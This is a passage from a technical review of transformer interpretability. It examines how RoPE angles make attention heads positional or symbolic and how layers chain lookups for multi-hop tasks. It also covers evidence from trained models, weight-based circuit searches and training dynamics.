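Across Gemma's heads, the two scores were negatively correlated, which Urrutia and colleagues see as strong empirical support for the exclusion principle. But part of that correlation comes from how the scores are calculated, which makes it impossible for any head to score low on both. The principle explains only why sharply focused heads don't score high on both.

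Their more informative finding came from RoPE, where a logit is a sum with one term for each pair of coordinates. They scored each term as if it were a separate head with a single angle. Gemma-2-2B has 128 such terms per head. As mentioned earlier, terms with slow angles were symbolic and terms with moderately fast angles were positional. For the very fastest angles, some heads had both high symbolic and high positional scores, which indicates nearly uniform attention.

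One head in layer 12 combined positional and symbolic behavior, scoring fairly high on both measures overall. Most of the length of its key vectors was in the slowest pairs, which behaved symbolically, and some was spread over intermediate pairs that behaved positionally.

The small models trained on the matched tasks show a similar split. Urrutia and colleagues calculated a typical angle for each layer, weighted by how much each angle was used. In the number model, this angle was between 0.27 and 1 radian per token in the first five layers and between 0.004 and 0.006 in the other seven. In the letter model, it was 0.087 in the first layer and between 0.003 and 0.012 in the rest.

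In 2024, before the scores were introduced, Barbero and colleagues found that the positional heads of Gemma 7B, including the previous-token head described earlier, relied mostly on the fastest angles. Their evidence came from the lengths of queries and keys and from the maps of selected heads, whereas the scores cover every head in a model.

Barbero and colleagues link the fastest angles to positional heads, while Urrutia and colleagues link them mostly to uniform attention. The choice of blocks may explain part of this difference. A previous-token head at the end of the binding prompt attends to the question, which the swaps don't affect, and averaging over a statement of several tokens blurs any preference for one exact position.

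A third line of evidence comes from *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026), which measures how much of the interaction between a head's queries and keys distinguishes one direction of distance from the other. The share of this directional content in the rotary part of the interaction correlated with previous-token behavior at 0.53 and 0.42 in two Pythia models and at 0.50 in a Llama model. In the Llama model, previous-token behavior also correlated with directional content at faster angles, at 0.68.

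### Controlling accuracy through the angles

These correlations don't show whether a head needs a certain RoPE angle to behave positionally or symbolically, so Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer models with one head and a single angle on two tasks. In the index task, the last token is a number j and the model must return the symbol at position j. In the retrieval task, the last token is a symbol and the model must return the integer paired with it earlier in the input.

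Each input had 32 tokens and a query, drawn from 16 symbols and 32 integers. The researchers trained a separate model for each task at each of ten angles. The angles ranged from zero, which is equivalent to no position encoding, to 2π/33 radians per token, which makes one full turn over the input. Each model trained for 100 epochs on 40,960 examples, with another 20,480 for validation.

Models with very slow angles did poorly on the index task because neighboring positions are almost impossible to tell apart at those angles. The slowest nonzero angle is about 0.00095 radians per token, close to the 0.001 in the earlier example. At π/33 radians per token, the gap between the logits of neighboring positions is about ten thousand times as large as at the slowest angle. Models with faster angles did poorly on the retrieval task because the rotation makes symbols hard to tell apart. A head with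 a single angle can distinguish 16 symbols by placing them 22.5 degrees apart around a circle, but the fastest angle turns the key by 10.9 degrees per token, so after about two tokens one symbol points almost where its neighbor should.

When the angle was too small for the index task, accuracy fell most for answers in the middle of the input, which produced a U-shaped curve. The researchers compare this to "lost in the middle", where language models tend to miss information in the middle of long texts. Nearby positions draw attention away from the correct one, and a position in the middle has them on both sides instead of only one. With an angle of π/33, vectors of length 1 and 33 positions, the correct position gets 6.3% of the attention when it is at either end and 4.2% when it is in the middle.

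When the rotation was too fast for retrieval, the curve was inverted, with the largest errors at the ends of the input. A head can compensate for the rotation at one distance by turning its queries in advance, and the best compromise is to align them with the middle of the input.

In earlier work on much larger models, Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models without rotating the slowest quarter of the pairs. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly on Wikipedia text, from 4.463 to 4.441, and barely changed on a second dataset, from 6.443 to 6.442. Removing all rotation raised it to 4.859 and 6.643. Language modelling evidently needs some rotation but can do without it in the slowest pairs, as one would expect if those pairs mainly match content.

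### Heads that need both

Some tasks require a single lookup to use both a symbol's identity and its position. In the partial induction task of Urrutia and colleagues, the query symbol occurs at least twice, paired with different integers, and the model must return the pair at the symbol's last occurrence. A symbolic head can't tell which occurrence is last, and a positional head can't find the symbol. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a simple one-layer model that solves the task has a head that acts neither positionally nor symbolically on any input.

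A head with two angles can attend to the latest occurrence of the query symbol. The first angle is zero, so its contribution to the logit depends only on how closely the symbols match. The second is small and adds a slight bonus for recent tokens. Suppose there are 16 symbols, the second angle is 0.01 radians, and the query symbol occurs 28 and 13 tokens back. The logits for these two occurrences are 1.961 and 1.992, while the most similar wrong symbol, one token back, gets 1.924. The later occurrence therefore has the highest logit, and no wrong symbol scores above either match. A larger second angle would make the bonus vary too much and could lift a wrong but recent symbol above the right one. In the experiments, models with one angle failed, while models with two succeeded as long as the second angle was not too large.

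An induction head is harder to classify, because the result depends on what the researcher swaps. In "Ruth Paul Tom Eva Ruth", the head at the final "Ruth" attends to "Paul" in position 2. Under the formal definition, the researcher permutes the key vectors at the head's own layer. The vector for "Paul" already contains the information that Ruth came before it, so attention follows that vector and the head acts symbolically. If the researcher instead swaps the words "Paul" and "Eva" in the text and runs the model again, the head looks positional, because in "Ruth Eva Tom Paul Ruth" it attends to "Eva", which is also in position 2.

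Swapping whole pairs gives "Tom Eva Ruth Paul Ruth", and attention follows "Paul" to position 4, as it should for a symbolic head. The binding experiment avoids the problem by swapping whole statements, and the letter task avoids it because every pair is a single token.

The usual test for induction heads can't distinguish positional heads from symbolic ones either. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a list of 1,000 tokens, repeated once, and averages the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. That token is always 999 positions back, so a head that always attended at that distance, whatever the tokens, would get a perfect induction score.

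Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to an apostrophe if it is the previous token and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. Swapping the apostrophe with an earlier token shifts the attention to the start marker, so the attention neither stays at the same position nor follows the apostrophe. Because cosine similarity ignores the size of the weights, the scores for this swap depend on the ratio between the small weights left at the two swapped positions.

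### What an average can hide

The definitions are relative to an input, so the same head can be positional on some inputs and symbolic on others. If a head is purely positional on half of the inputs and purely symbolic on the rest, its average scores are both about 0.5. It therefore doesn't count as pure, even though it is pure on each input.

Heads in large models do change roles. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied heads that copy from a sentence hidden in a long text. They counted a head as active if its highest attention weight fell on a token in that sentence and the model produced the same token next. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at an average step, but 238 were active at least once. Of the heads active at either of two consecutive steps, only about 28% were active at both. Disabling the active heads at each step reduced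 accuracy far more than disabling the same number of heads with the best average record. These results concern copying, not the positional or symbolic scores, but they show that an average over inputs can hide large changes in which heads are active.

Scores from the last token alone have a similar limitation. In the number example "p q r s 1 3 1 2", a layer might copy r to position 6, which holds the 3, so that a later layer can fetch it from there. That copy uses the query at position 6, but the scores measure only the query at position 8. The layer could act positionally at one of these positions and differently at the other.

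### Scores and causes

A head's score describes only where the head attends. It does not describe what the rest of the layer does or whether the model uses what the head retrieves. Urrutia and colleagues construct a three-token retrieval example in which a positional head gives fixed weights of 0.67 and 0.09 to the two earlier tokens and 0.24 to the query. An MLP after the head can read the identities of the query and the other tokens from the weighted sum and pick the pair that matches, so the layer solves a symbolic task even though its attention is entirely positional.

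*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that attention patterns are useful for forming hypotheses, but that only an intervention can show which heads drive a model's behavior. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), the researchers disabled the five heads with the highest induction scores in each of several models. Depending on the model, this removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain on repeated random text. A head can therefore have a high score even if it contributes little or other heads do the same work.

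*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small, sets three conditions for using ablation to support a causal claim about a single head. First, the ablation must remove only that head. Zeroing part of the layer's output after the model has mixed the heads together does not meet this condition. Second, the performance measure must be continuous and not already near its minimum or maximum. Third, the effect must be larger than that of removing comparable heads, measured on data that was not used to choose the head.

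The mixing problem disappears when each layer has only one head, but removing that head also removes the layer's only means of moving information between positions. A drop in accuracy would therefore show that the model needs the layer, but not that it needs the head's positional or symbolic behavior. Restricting the angles tests that behavior more directly, but Urrutia and colleagues did this only in single-layer models, training a separate model for each angle.

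## How a head performs a hop and how layers chain hops

Urrutia and colleagues followed the attention in their number and letter models, on inputs the models had answered correctly, to find out what the layers do with the tokens their heads attend to. They found that the layers mainly repeat three simple operations, which they call Selective Index, Retrieval and Reflexive. Each works on all positions of a sequence at once.

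### The three operations

Selective Index performs a hop in the number task. At a position that holds the number s, it looks at the token s places back. If that token is a letter, it replaces the number. If it is another number, the position doesn't change. Positions that already hold letters keep them.

Retrieval performs a hop in the letter task. At a position that holds a letter pair, it finds the earlier pair whose first letter matches the current pair's second letter, and replaces the current pair with that one. It does this whether the pair it finds ends in a letter or a number. Letter-number pairs stay as they are.

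Reflexive leaves every token unchanged. The two models need it because they have 12 layers but no chain in their data takes more than four hops, so an answer must stay unchanged through at least eight layers after the model reaches it.

Applying a hop more times than necessary doesn't change the result, because Selective Index leaves letters unchanged and Retrieval leaves letter-number pairs unchanged. A model can therefore apply the same operations to every input without first computing how many hops the input requires. Urrutia and colleagues write the whole computation as h applications of Selective Index or Retrieval, where h is the largest number of hops, followed by Reflexive in all remaining layers. The answer is then the token at the last position.

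### Two examples, layer by layer

The table shows what Selective Index does to the number input used earlier.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | p | q | r | s | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| After layer 1 | p | q | r | s | s | r | 1 | 2 |
| After layer 2 | p | q | r | s | s | r | r | r |

In layer 1, the 1 at position 5 leads to s and the 3 at position 6 leads to r, so each position copies its letter. The query at position 8 points to position 6, but that position still holds a 3 when the layer reads it, so the query stays a 2. In layer 2, position 6 holds r, and the query copies it. The query points to position 6 in both layers, while the answer moves along the chain to the query.

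Retrieval changes the letter input as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | c2 | a5 | d1 | ec | ba | ge |
| After layer 1 | c2 | a5 | d1 | c2 | a5 | ec |
| After layer 2 | c2 | a5 | d1 | c2 | a5 | c2 |

In layer 1, the query's position changes from ge to ec, while position 4 becomes c2 and position 5 becomes a5. Because the query's position now holds ec, layer 2 looks for a pair that begins with c. Positions 1 and 4 both hold c2, so copying either gives the same result. Here the content of the query's position moves along the chain, one pair per layer, until it reaches the answer.

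The copying rules differ because a number's meaning depends on its position. Suppose the query in the first example copied the 3 from position 6 before that position held a letter. Three places back from position 8 is position 5, which holds an s after layer 1, so the model would answer s instead of r. A letter pair keeps its meaning when it moves, because ec leads to c2 from any later position.

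### A layer that finds a token by position

Urrutia and colleagues prove that a single attention layer with one head and one RoPE angle can perform either kind of hop, for inputs up to any fixed length. The proof gives explicit queries, keys and values, which can be compared with those of a trained model.

For Selective Index, the attention must not depend on what the earlier tokens are, so every token gets the same key, a vector v of length 1. The distance is in the query. If the token is the number s, its query is v turned back by s steps. Between a query at position n and a key at position j, RoPE adds a relative rotation of n − j steps. That leaves the two vectors n − j − s steps apart, so

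logit = cos((n − j − s)θ)

where θ is the angle of one step. At j = n − s, exactly s places back, the rotations cancel and the logit reaches its maximum of 1. The previous-token head that Barbero and colleagues constructed works in the same way, except that it turns every query back by one step, whatever the token.

The next table gives the logits for the query 2 at position 8, with θ = 0.866 radians, the typical angle in layers 2 to 4 of the number model.

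| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | p | q | r | s | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Logit | −0.37 | −0.95 | −0.86 | −0.16 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 | −0.16 |

Position 6 has the highest logit, but with vectors this short it gets only 28% of the attention. A query ten times as long raises its share to 94%.

The maximum is unique only if no whole number of steps within the input adds up to a whole number of turns. The proof requires θ to be irrational, which isn't quite enough, because 2π/5 is irrational but five steps of it make a full turn. Steps that nearly make a full turn can also be a problem. With θ = 0.866, seven steps come close, so a token seven places from the correct one has a logit of 0.98. A trained head can lower the logits of such tokens by using several of its 64 angles together. If it gives equal weight to the angles 0.866 and 1, no wrong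 token within 16 places of the correct one has a logit above 0.86.

The attention finds the right place whether or not a letter stands there. The value matrix makes the operation selective by doubling letters and turning numbers into zero. The layer then adds the value to the vector already at the query's position, which leads to one of three results:

- If a number points to a letter, the new vector contains the number once and the letter twice, and the readout picks the letter.
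- If a number points to another number, the layer adds nothing, and the position keeps its number.
- If the position holds a letter, its query is v itself, so the position attends to itself and its letter becomes stronger.

The theorem covers only one such layer followed by a readout. In a stack, a position that has just copied a letter would still contain its old number, and the next layer would build its query from both. Position 6 of the example would then hold a 3 along with a doubled r, and its logits for itself and for position 5 would be almost equal, at 1.14 and 1.13. Something has to remove the old number between layers, and the trained model's MLPs could do this.

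### A layer that finds a token by identity

For Retrieval, each letter gets its own direction in a plane. With eight letters, the directions are 45 degrees apart. A pair's key points in the direction of its first letter, and its query points in the direction of its second, so the query lines up with the key of a pair that starts with that second letter. A letter-number pair has no second letter, so its query uses the first one and lines up with its own key or that of an identical copy.

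Let k be the number of the key's first letter in the alphabet and m the number of the query's second letter, and write ω for the angle between neighboring letters. Then

logit = cos((k − m)ω + (n − j)θ)

The first term measures how far apart the letters are. The second comes from RoPE, and it only gets in the way here. If θ is zero, this term vanishes and the head is purely symbolic. The query ge, whose second letter is e, then gives these logits:

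| Pair | c2 | a5 | d1 | ec | ba | ge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | c | a | d | e | b | g |
| Logit | 0 | −1 | 0.71 | 1 | −0.71 | 0 |

The match has the highest logit, and d1 has the second highest because d is next to e in the alphabet. Longer vectors again concentrate more attention on the match. If the match's logit exceeds every other by at least Δ and the head multiplies all logits by β, the match gets at least 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−βΔ)) of the attention, where n is the number of tokens. With 17 tokens and the lead of 0.29 in this example, β = 20 gives the match at least 96%.

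With a nonzero θ, the rotation gradually turns one letter's direction towards the next letter's. The construction still works for inputs of up to n₀ tokens if θ is smaller than ω/(2n₀), which keeps the total rotation below half the spacing between letters. For eight letters and 17 tokens, the limit on θ is about 0.023 radians.

The value matrix copies the matching pair unchanged, and the layer discards the old pair, whereas an ordinary transformer layer would add the copy to it. Urrutia and colleagues made this simplification to keep the proof short, and they note that the construction also works with a residual stream.

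Both constructions include a form of Reflexive. In the first, a letter attends to its own position, which is positional behavior. In the second, a letter-number pair attends to any copy of itself, which is symbolic. Urrutia and colleagues' theory allows the number model to use either form once its answer has arrived, but they found that it preserves the answer symbolically.

### What each type of head cannot do

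A purely symbolic head cannot index, because swapping two letters can change the answer but not the head's output. For example, the answer to "p q r 2" is q, and the answer to "p r q 2" is r. A symbolic head gives each letter the same weight in both inputs, and a weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Since the last token is also the same, no MLP after the head can tell the two inputs apart. Urrutia and colleagues (2025) proved this for any one-layer model, whatever its values and MLP.

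A similar swap shows why a purely positional head cannot retrieve. The answer to "c2 a5 gc" is c2. Suppose the head copies tokens unchanged and the model outputs the token with the most attention. For the model to answer correctly, the head must give position 1 more attention than position 2. In "a5 c2 gc", a positional head keeps the same attention weights, so the model answers a5, although the correct answer is still c2.

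The second proof makes stronger assumptions, namely that the values are the tokens themselves and that nothing processes the head's output before the readout. An MLP after the head can overcome this limit. The letter model has MLPs, so the theorem alone does not show that the model must use symbolic heads.

Both proofs also concern a single layer. In a deeper model, an early layer could write each token's position into its vector, and a later head could then match positions the way it matches letters. The proofs exclude only heads that are purely of the wrong type, not mixed ones, so they don't fully support Urrutia and colleagues' conclusion that a model must implement Selective Index positionally and Retrieval symbolically.

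### Evidence from the trained models

The attention patterns of the number model closely follow Selective Index. Urrutia and colleagues give an example in which the chain ends with a 6 that points to the letter n. In the first layer, the position with the 6 attends mostly to n and copies it. In the second layer, a position with a 2 attends to the 6's position and copies n from there. The query, also a 2, attends two places back in the second and third layers but receives no letter because none has arrived there yet. In the fourth layer, n has arrived and the query copies it.

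In two of the layers, the query attends to the right place without copying anything. This matches the construction, in which attention depends only on distance and the values determine whether anything is copied. The researchers interpret the letter model's patterns the same way, but they don't report how many of the correctly solved inputs follow them.

The queries and keys provide a second line of evidence. In the second layer of the number model, Urrutia and colleagues picked the RoPE angle that contributed most to the attention and plotted the vectors in its plane. The keys pointed in roughly the same direction and the queries fanned out, much as in the construction. They had already reported this arrangement in their 2025 paper, in one-layer models trained to return the symbol at a given position. During training, the keys in those models gathered in one direction while the queries spread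 out according to the requested position. A head in the large model Gemma-2-2B showed a similar arrangement at an angle where it attended by position.

The typical angles given earlier also fit. In the number model, the first four layers have angles of about 0.87 radians or more, so there is one fast layer for each hop of the longest chains. The last seven layers have much smaller angles, which suit a symbolic Reflexive.

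In the letter model, every layer except the first has an angle below the Retrieval construction's limit of 0.023 radians per position. The first layer's angle, 0.087, is too large because it adds up to 79 degrees over 16 positions, and neighboring letters are only 45 degrees apart. But each layer's figure summarizes many angles, so the first layer may still match letters using smaller ones.

Urrutia and colleagues report no ablation and no activation patching, a test in which researchers replace part of a model's internal state with the state from another input. In the number example, they could take the vector at position 6 after the first layer, which has just received r, and replace it with the vector from an input where the same position has received q. If the model's answer depends on that vector, it should change to q. Without such a test, the evidence shows that the trained models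 resemble the constructions, but not that their answers depend on these mechanisms.

### Fewer layers than hops

A 12-layer model that performs one hop per layer can follow a chain of at most 12 hops. Urrutia and colleagues mention that models sometimes learn shortcuts that cover more than one hop in a layer. They suspect that these shortcuts help with longer chains but make the models less robust on longer inputs.

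Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* (2024) that a transformer can follow k hops with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of k. The transformer processes each position's part of the chain at the same time, then joins the parts.

In the four-hop input "c2 dc ed fe gf", the query gf leads through fe, ed and dc to c2. Each position keeps its original pair as an address and separately stores the furthest pair it has reached.

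| Original pair | gf (query) | fe | ed | dc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached after layer 1 | fe | ed | dc | c2 |
| Reached after layer 2 | ed | dc | c2 | c2 |
| Reached after layer 3 | c2 | c2 | c2 | c2 |

After layer 2, the query has taken two hops and reached ed. Retrieval would next look for a pair that begins with d and reach dc, leaving one more hop for a fourth layer. The faster method instead goes to the position whose original pair was ed and copies the pair that position has reached, c2. That position has also taken two hops, so the query has now taken four.

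From the second layer on, each layer doubles the number of hops, so the total goes from one to two, then four, then eight. Twelve layers would be enough for 2,048 hops.

Doubling works in the number task too, but the model has to add numbers. In "p q r s 1 3 1 2", the query's step of 2 leads back to a 3, and adding them gives a single step of 5 from position 8 back to r. Selective Index can't use this method because it discards the 3.

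Sanford and colleagues also showed that about log k layers are necessary if the model isn't too wide. This result depends on an unproved conjecture about how many rounds of communication parallel computers need to distinguish one long cycle from two shorter ones.

Doubling would not have helped the number and letter models much, because it would only shorten a four-hop chain from four layers to three, and these models have 12 layers.

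### Backward steps in a tree

An earlier study, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024), describes a model that joins partial chains. The model is a transformer with six layers and one head per layer, trained to find paths in trees. Each input lists the edges of a random binary tree with 16 nodes, then names the goal (a leaf) and the root. The model must output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the complete path right for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

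Suppose the edges are 1→2, 1→3, 2→4 and 4→5, the goal is 5, and the model has to choose the first step from the root, 1. It can go to 2 or 3, and only 2 leads to the goal. The model finds this out by working backwards:

1. The first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the end of the last edge now contains the information "5, reached from 4". It also copies the goal, 5, to the last position of the input.
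2. The head in the second layer finds the edge that ends in 5 and copies its start, 4, to the last position.
3. The head in the third layer finds the edge that ends in 4 and copies 2. Since 2 is a child of the root, it is the next step.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads in steps 2 and 3 deduction heads. They are induction heads in reverse. Given "a b … b", a deduction head returns "a". The first layer only prepares the edges, so six layers allow five backward steps.

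Linear probes are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's vectors. At the end of an edge, a probe's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) for identifying the whole edge rose from 0.11 before the first layer to a perfect 1.00 after it.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it, so the researchers also used causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input where the hypothesis predicts the same result. If the head in the third layer always writes the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position. After such replacements, the model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five steps. On longer paths, the hypothesis still explained most of what the first four layers did, but replacements in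 the last two layers led the model to give wrong answers with high confidence.

For paths of more than five steps, the model starts the same backward search from several nodes at once. It stores the partial paths at positions whose content it no longer needs, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. For example, the search stored at the last position may have gone from the goal back to node B, while the one stored at a register token has gone from B back to node A. The model can then join the two paths to get from the goal to A without using a separate layer for each step. Doubling relies on the same kind of joining, but here it only supplements a step-by-step search.

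The researchers used a probe to recover the partial paths from the register tokens' vectors after the fourth layer, with an F1 score of 0.93. They then replaced these vectors with ones from a different tree. This made no difference for paths of up to four steps and very little for five, but it had a marked effect on longer ones. So the model relies on the stored paths when it runs out of layers.

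When the search still does not reach far enough, the model's output is a guess based on its last two heads. These raise the scores of the current node's children, except for leaves, which have no children to continue the path. The guess works especially well on long paths because trees with long paths have fewer branches in this dataset.

These tests go further than the evidence for the number and letter models, but they cover a narrower set of inputs. Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled edges but analyzed only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. Early observations suggested that the model uses similar mechanisms for other orders, with different register tokens.

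### Two-hop circuits found in the weights

Musat and colleagues searched for circuits directly in the weights instead of starting from attention patterns. They trained attention-only transformers with five layers and one head per layer on two-hop induction, as in the earlier example "b c a b d e a", where the answer is c. They used the results of both hops as training targets, so these models, unlike the number and letter models, got direct feedback on the intermediate result.

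A two-layer model has 28 elementary directions, and a five-layer model has 1,428. The number grows so fast because a head can compare anything that earlier heads have written at one position with anything they have written at another.

The search starts with all the directions and repeatedly drops the one whose removal raises the loss least. It stops when any further removal would push the loss above a set limit. In two trained models, the search left circuits of seven and five directions.

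The smaller circuit uses only the first three layers. Its directions imply the following steps for "b c a b d e a":

1. The first layer copies each token's predecessor, so the position of c also contains "preceded by b", and the position of the second b contains "preceded by a".
2. In the second layer, the second b attends to the token preceded by b, which is c, and stores a copy of it.
3. In the third layer, the final a attends to the token preceded by a, which is the second b, and copies the c stored there.

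The answer moves towards the query, as in the number task, even though both lookups match identities. In the letter model, the content of the query's position instead moves forward along the chain, so a symbolic task doesn't determine which way information moves. The route in the smaller circuit works only if "b c" comes before "a b", because a decoder-only model can't attend to later positions. The training data always used this order.

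The larger circuit seems to work similarly, but its last lookup matches positions instead of tokens. The third layer finds the second b and, at the same time, stores the c at that b's position. The fourth layer then returns to that position and retrieves the c.

Musat and colleagues tested both circuits by removing everything else from the weights.

| What remains | Accuracy, larger circuit | Accuracy, smaller circuit |
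|---|---|---|
| Whole trained model | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| All 1,428 directions | 0.953 | 0.906 |
| The circuit (7 or 5 directions) | 0.922 | 0.844 |
| Its 4 essential directions | 0.594 | 0.719 |

The four essential directions are those a textbook description of chained induction heads would include. The others, which Musat and colleagues call aiding directions, are harder to predict. The smaller circuit has only one aiding direction, which makes the second layer attend less to tokens identical to the current token.

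The table shows that without the aiding directions, accuracy falls by 33 percentage points in the larger circuit and by 12 or 13 in the smaller one. The researchers call the benefit of these directions marginal in their main text, but acknowledge in the appendix that it is much more than a slight refinement. Small differences in the table mean little, however. Every accuracy in it corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 64, so the researchers may have tested the circuits on as few as 64 questions.

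## How the heads form during training

Guo and colleagues examined their three-layer model at several points in training and found two mechanisms. The model first learned to guess among the possible answers, and only later learned to follow the chain.

### From guessing to following the chain

Each input contains five two-hop chains. One chain might be "Ruth Paul" and "Paul Ida", where each pair names a parent and then their child. Ruth is the source, Paul the bridge and Ida the end. The first pair of a chain always comes before the second, but pairs from other chains can stand between them. The input finishes with the source of one chain, and the model has to output that chain's end. The other four chains are distractors.

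The five chains use 15 of the 30 labels, and the labels are reassigned for every sequence. Guo and colleagues trained the model on 512 new sequences per step for 10,000 steps. An untrained model gives each label a probability of about 3%, for a loss of 3.40. By step 400, the model had learned that the answer is an end token, but not which one. It gave each of the five ends about the same probability, at most 20%, so its loss was at least 1.61. Around step 800 accuracy jumped, and the model soon answered almost every question correctly. The researchers report consistent results across random seeds but don't say how many seeds they tried.

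Even guessing takes some work, because the model can't memorise which labels are ends. Paul and Ida both appear as the child in a pair. They differ only in that Paul also appears as a parent, and the model at step 400 uses this difference:

1. In the second layer, each child attends equally to all the parents before it and stores a mixture of them.
2. In the third layer, the query attends equally to all the children. The value of each child raises the score of its own label and lowers the scores of the parents stored there.

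In a hypothetical example with two chains, "Ruth Paul Tom Eva Paul Ida Eva Max", each child adds 1 to its own score and subtracts 0.5 from the score of every earlier parent.

| Child | Ruth | Tom | Paul | Eva | Ida | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eva | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ida | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Max | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
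| Total | −2 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The sources only lose, the ends only gain, and the bridges do both. Eva's gain and loss only partly cancel, but Eva still ends up below Ida and Max. Ida and Max tie for the top whether the query is Ruth or Tom, so the model can do no better than pick one of them at random.

The logit lens shows the same pattern in the trained weights. At step 400, the value vector of an end token added 7.14 to that token's own score and subtracted 1.55 from the scores of the bridges before it. It subtracted only 0.02 from the scores of the bridges after it, so the model had not simply memorised that certain labels are bad answers. Since 1.55 is small next to 7.14, a bridge probably loses most of its score only when several later children lower it.

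By step 2,000, well after the jump, an end token took 4.80 from earlier bridges, so this part of the guessing mechanism kept growing after the model had stopped guessing. Guo and colleagues don't say whether it still affected the answers.

The paper's description of the first layer is inconsistent. According to the main text, this layer copies each parent to its child even during the guessing stage, but the attention map for step 400 shows every token attending uniformly to all earlier tokens. The model could guess without this copying, because parents and children alternate in the input and can be distinguished by position alone. If the map is typical, the previous-token head formed only after step 400, together with the rest of the final mechanism.

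Guo and colleagues call that final mechanism the sequential query. For the query Ruth, it works as follows:

1. The first layer copies each parent to its child, so Paul's position also holds Ruth, and Ida's also holds Paul.
2. In the second layer, the query attends to the child whose stored parent is Ruth and copies that child, Paul.
3. In the third layer, the query looks for the child whose stored parent is Paul and copies Ida.

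The first layer only prepares the pairs. In each later layer, the content at the query's position advances one hop along the chain, as it does in the letter model, so k hops take k + 1 layers.

### The mechanism the model did not learn

Another solution, which Guo and colleagues call the double induction head, joins partial chains, as in Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky's construction. Its first layer is the same. In the second layer, Ida's position, which already holds Paul, attends to the earlier Paul and copies Ruth, the parent stored there. In the third layer, the query Ruth can attend directly to Ida's position because it now holds Ruth.

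The model learned the sequential query anyway. Guo and colleagues observe this preference but don't explain it. In their introduction, they present the three-parameter model described below as a way to study it, but that model contains only the sequential query, so they can't use it to compare the two.

Double induction saves no layers on two-hop tasks, because both mechanisms take three. If each joining layer doubles the length of the partial chains, double induction first saves a layer at four hops, where it takes four layers instead of five. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training fails to produce a shallower solution when one exists.

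The result was consistent across seeds, so something still favors the sequential query. The order of the facts can't be the reason, because double induction requires the first pair of a chain to come before the second, and in this dataset it always does.

A more plausible reason is that double induction requires more of the value vectors. The sequential query copies only labels that tokens hold from the start, first Paul and then Ida. Double induction has to pass on a label that has already moved once, since Ruth reaches Ida's position by way of Paul's. Guo and colleagues averaged each token's value vectors over 512 sequences and found that the averages quickly became able to predict the token itself during training. The values may therefore already suit the sequential query by the time the lookups form. An experiment could test this by initializing the model with values that pass on labels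 copied from other tokens as readily as a token's own.

### Why accuracy jumps

To find out which mechanism causes which part of the learning curve, Guo and colleagues replaced the transformer with a three-parameter model, following Gautam Reddy's earlier work on induction heads. The parameter α controls how strongly a child attends to its parent in the first layer, β controls how strongly the query attends to the bridge in the second, and γ controls how strongly the query attends to the end in the third.

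The model approximates each attention weight by

S(u, M) = e^u / (e^u + M)

This is the weight of a token with logit u among M others whose logits are zero. With N for the length of the input (23) and V for the number of labels (30), their definitions reduce to

w₁ = S(α, N)

w₂ = S(β w₁, 2N)

w₃ = S(γ w₁ w₂, 2N)

loss = −log S(30 w₃, V)

The second lookup depends on w₁ because the query finds the bridge by matching the parent stored at the bridge's position, and w₁ determines how well that parent is stored. The third lookup depends on both earlier weights because it compares the copy of the bridge that the query has retrieved with the copy of the parent stored with the end.

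This model keeps the three steps of the sequential query and the softmax that links them. It has no MLPs, and it cannot guess, because all logits outside the correct path are zero and only the correct end contributes to the output. Guo and colleagues use it to test two hypotheses:

- If guessing causes the slow learning before the jump, this phase should disappear.
- If the sequential query causes the jump, the jump should remain.

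Both predictions came true. The loss stayed the same for about 1,000 steps and then dropped suddenly, while all three parameters rose together.

The equations show why the drop is sudden. In the next table, γ is 10 and the first two attention weights are equal.

| w₁ and w₂ | w₃, attention to the answer | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.051 | 13% |
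| 0.5 | 0.21 | 95% |
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 100% |

Increasing the first two weights from 0.1 to 0.3 barely raises the probability, but the next increase raises it from 13% to 95%. The model's performance can therefore appear to improve suddenly even when the weights improve gradually.

The gradients add to this effect. If all three parameters start at zero, small changes in α and β don't affect the loss, because they act only through γ. And γ has very little effect at first, because w₁ times w₂ is about 0.0009. But as each parameter grows, it increases the gradient for the others, so all three grow faster.

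Doubling the input length would cut the first gradient on γ to about an eighth. This fits an earlier finding, cited by Musat and colleagues, that induction heads are harder to learn in long sequences.

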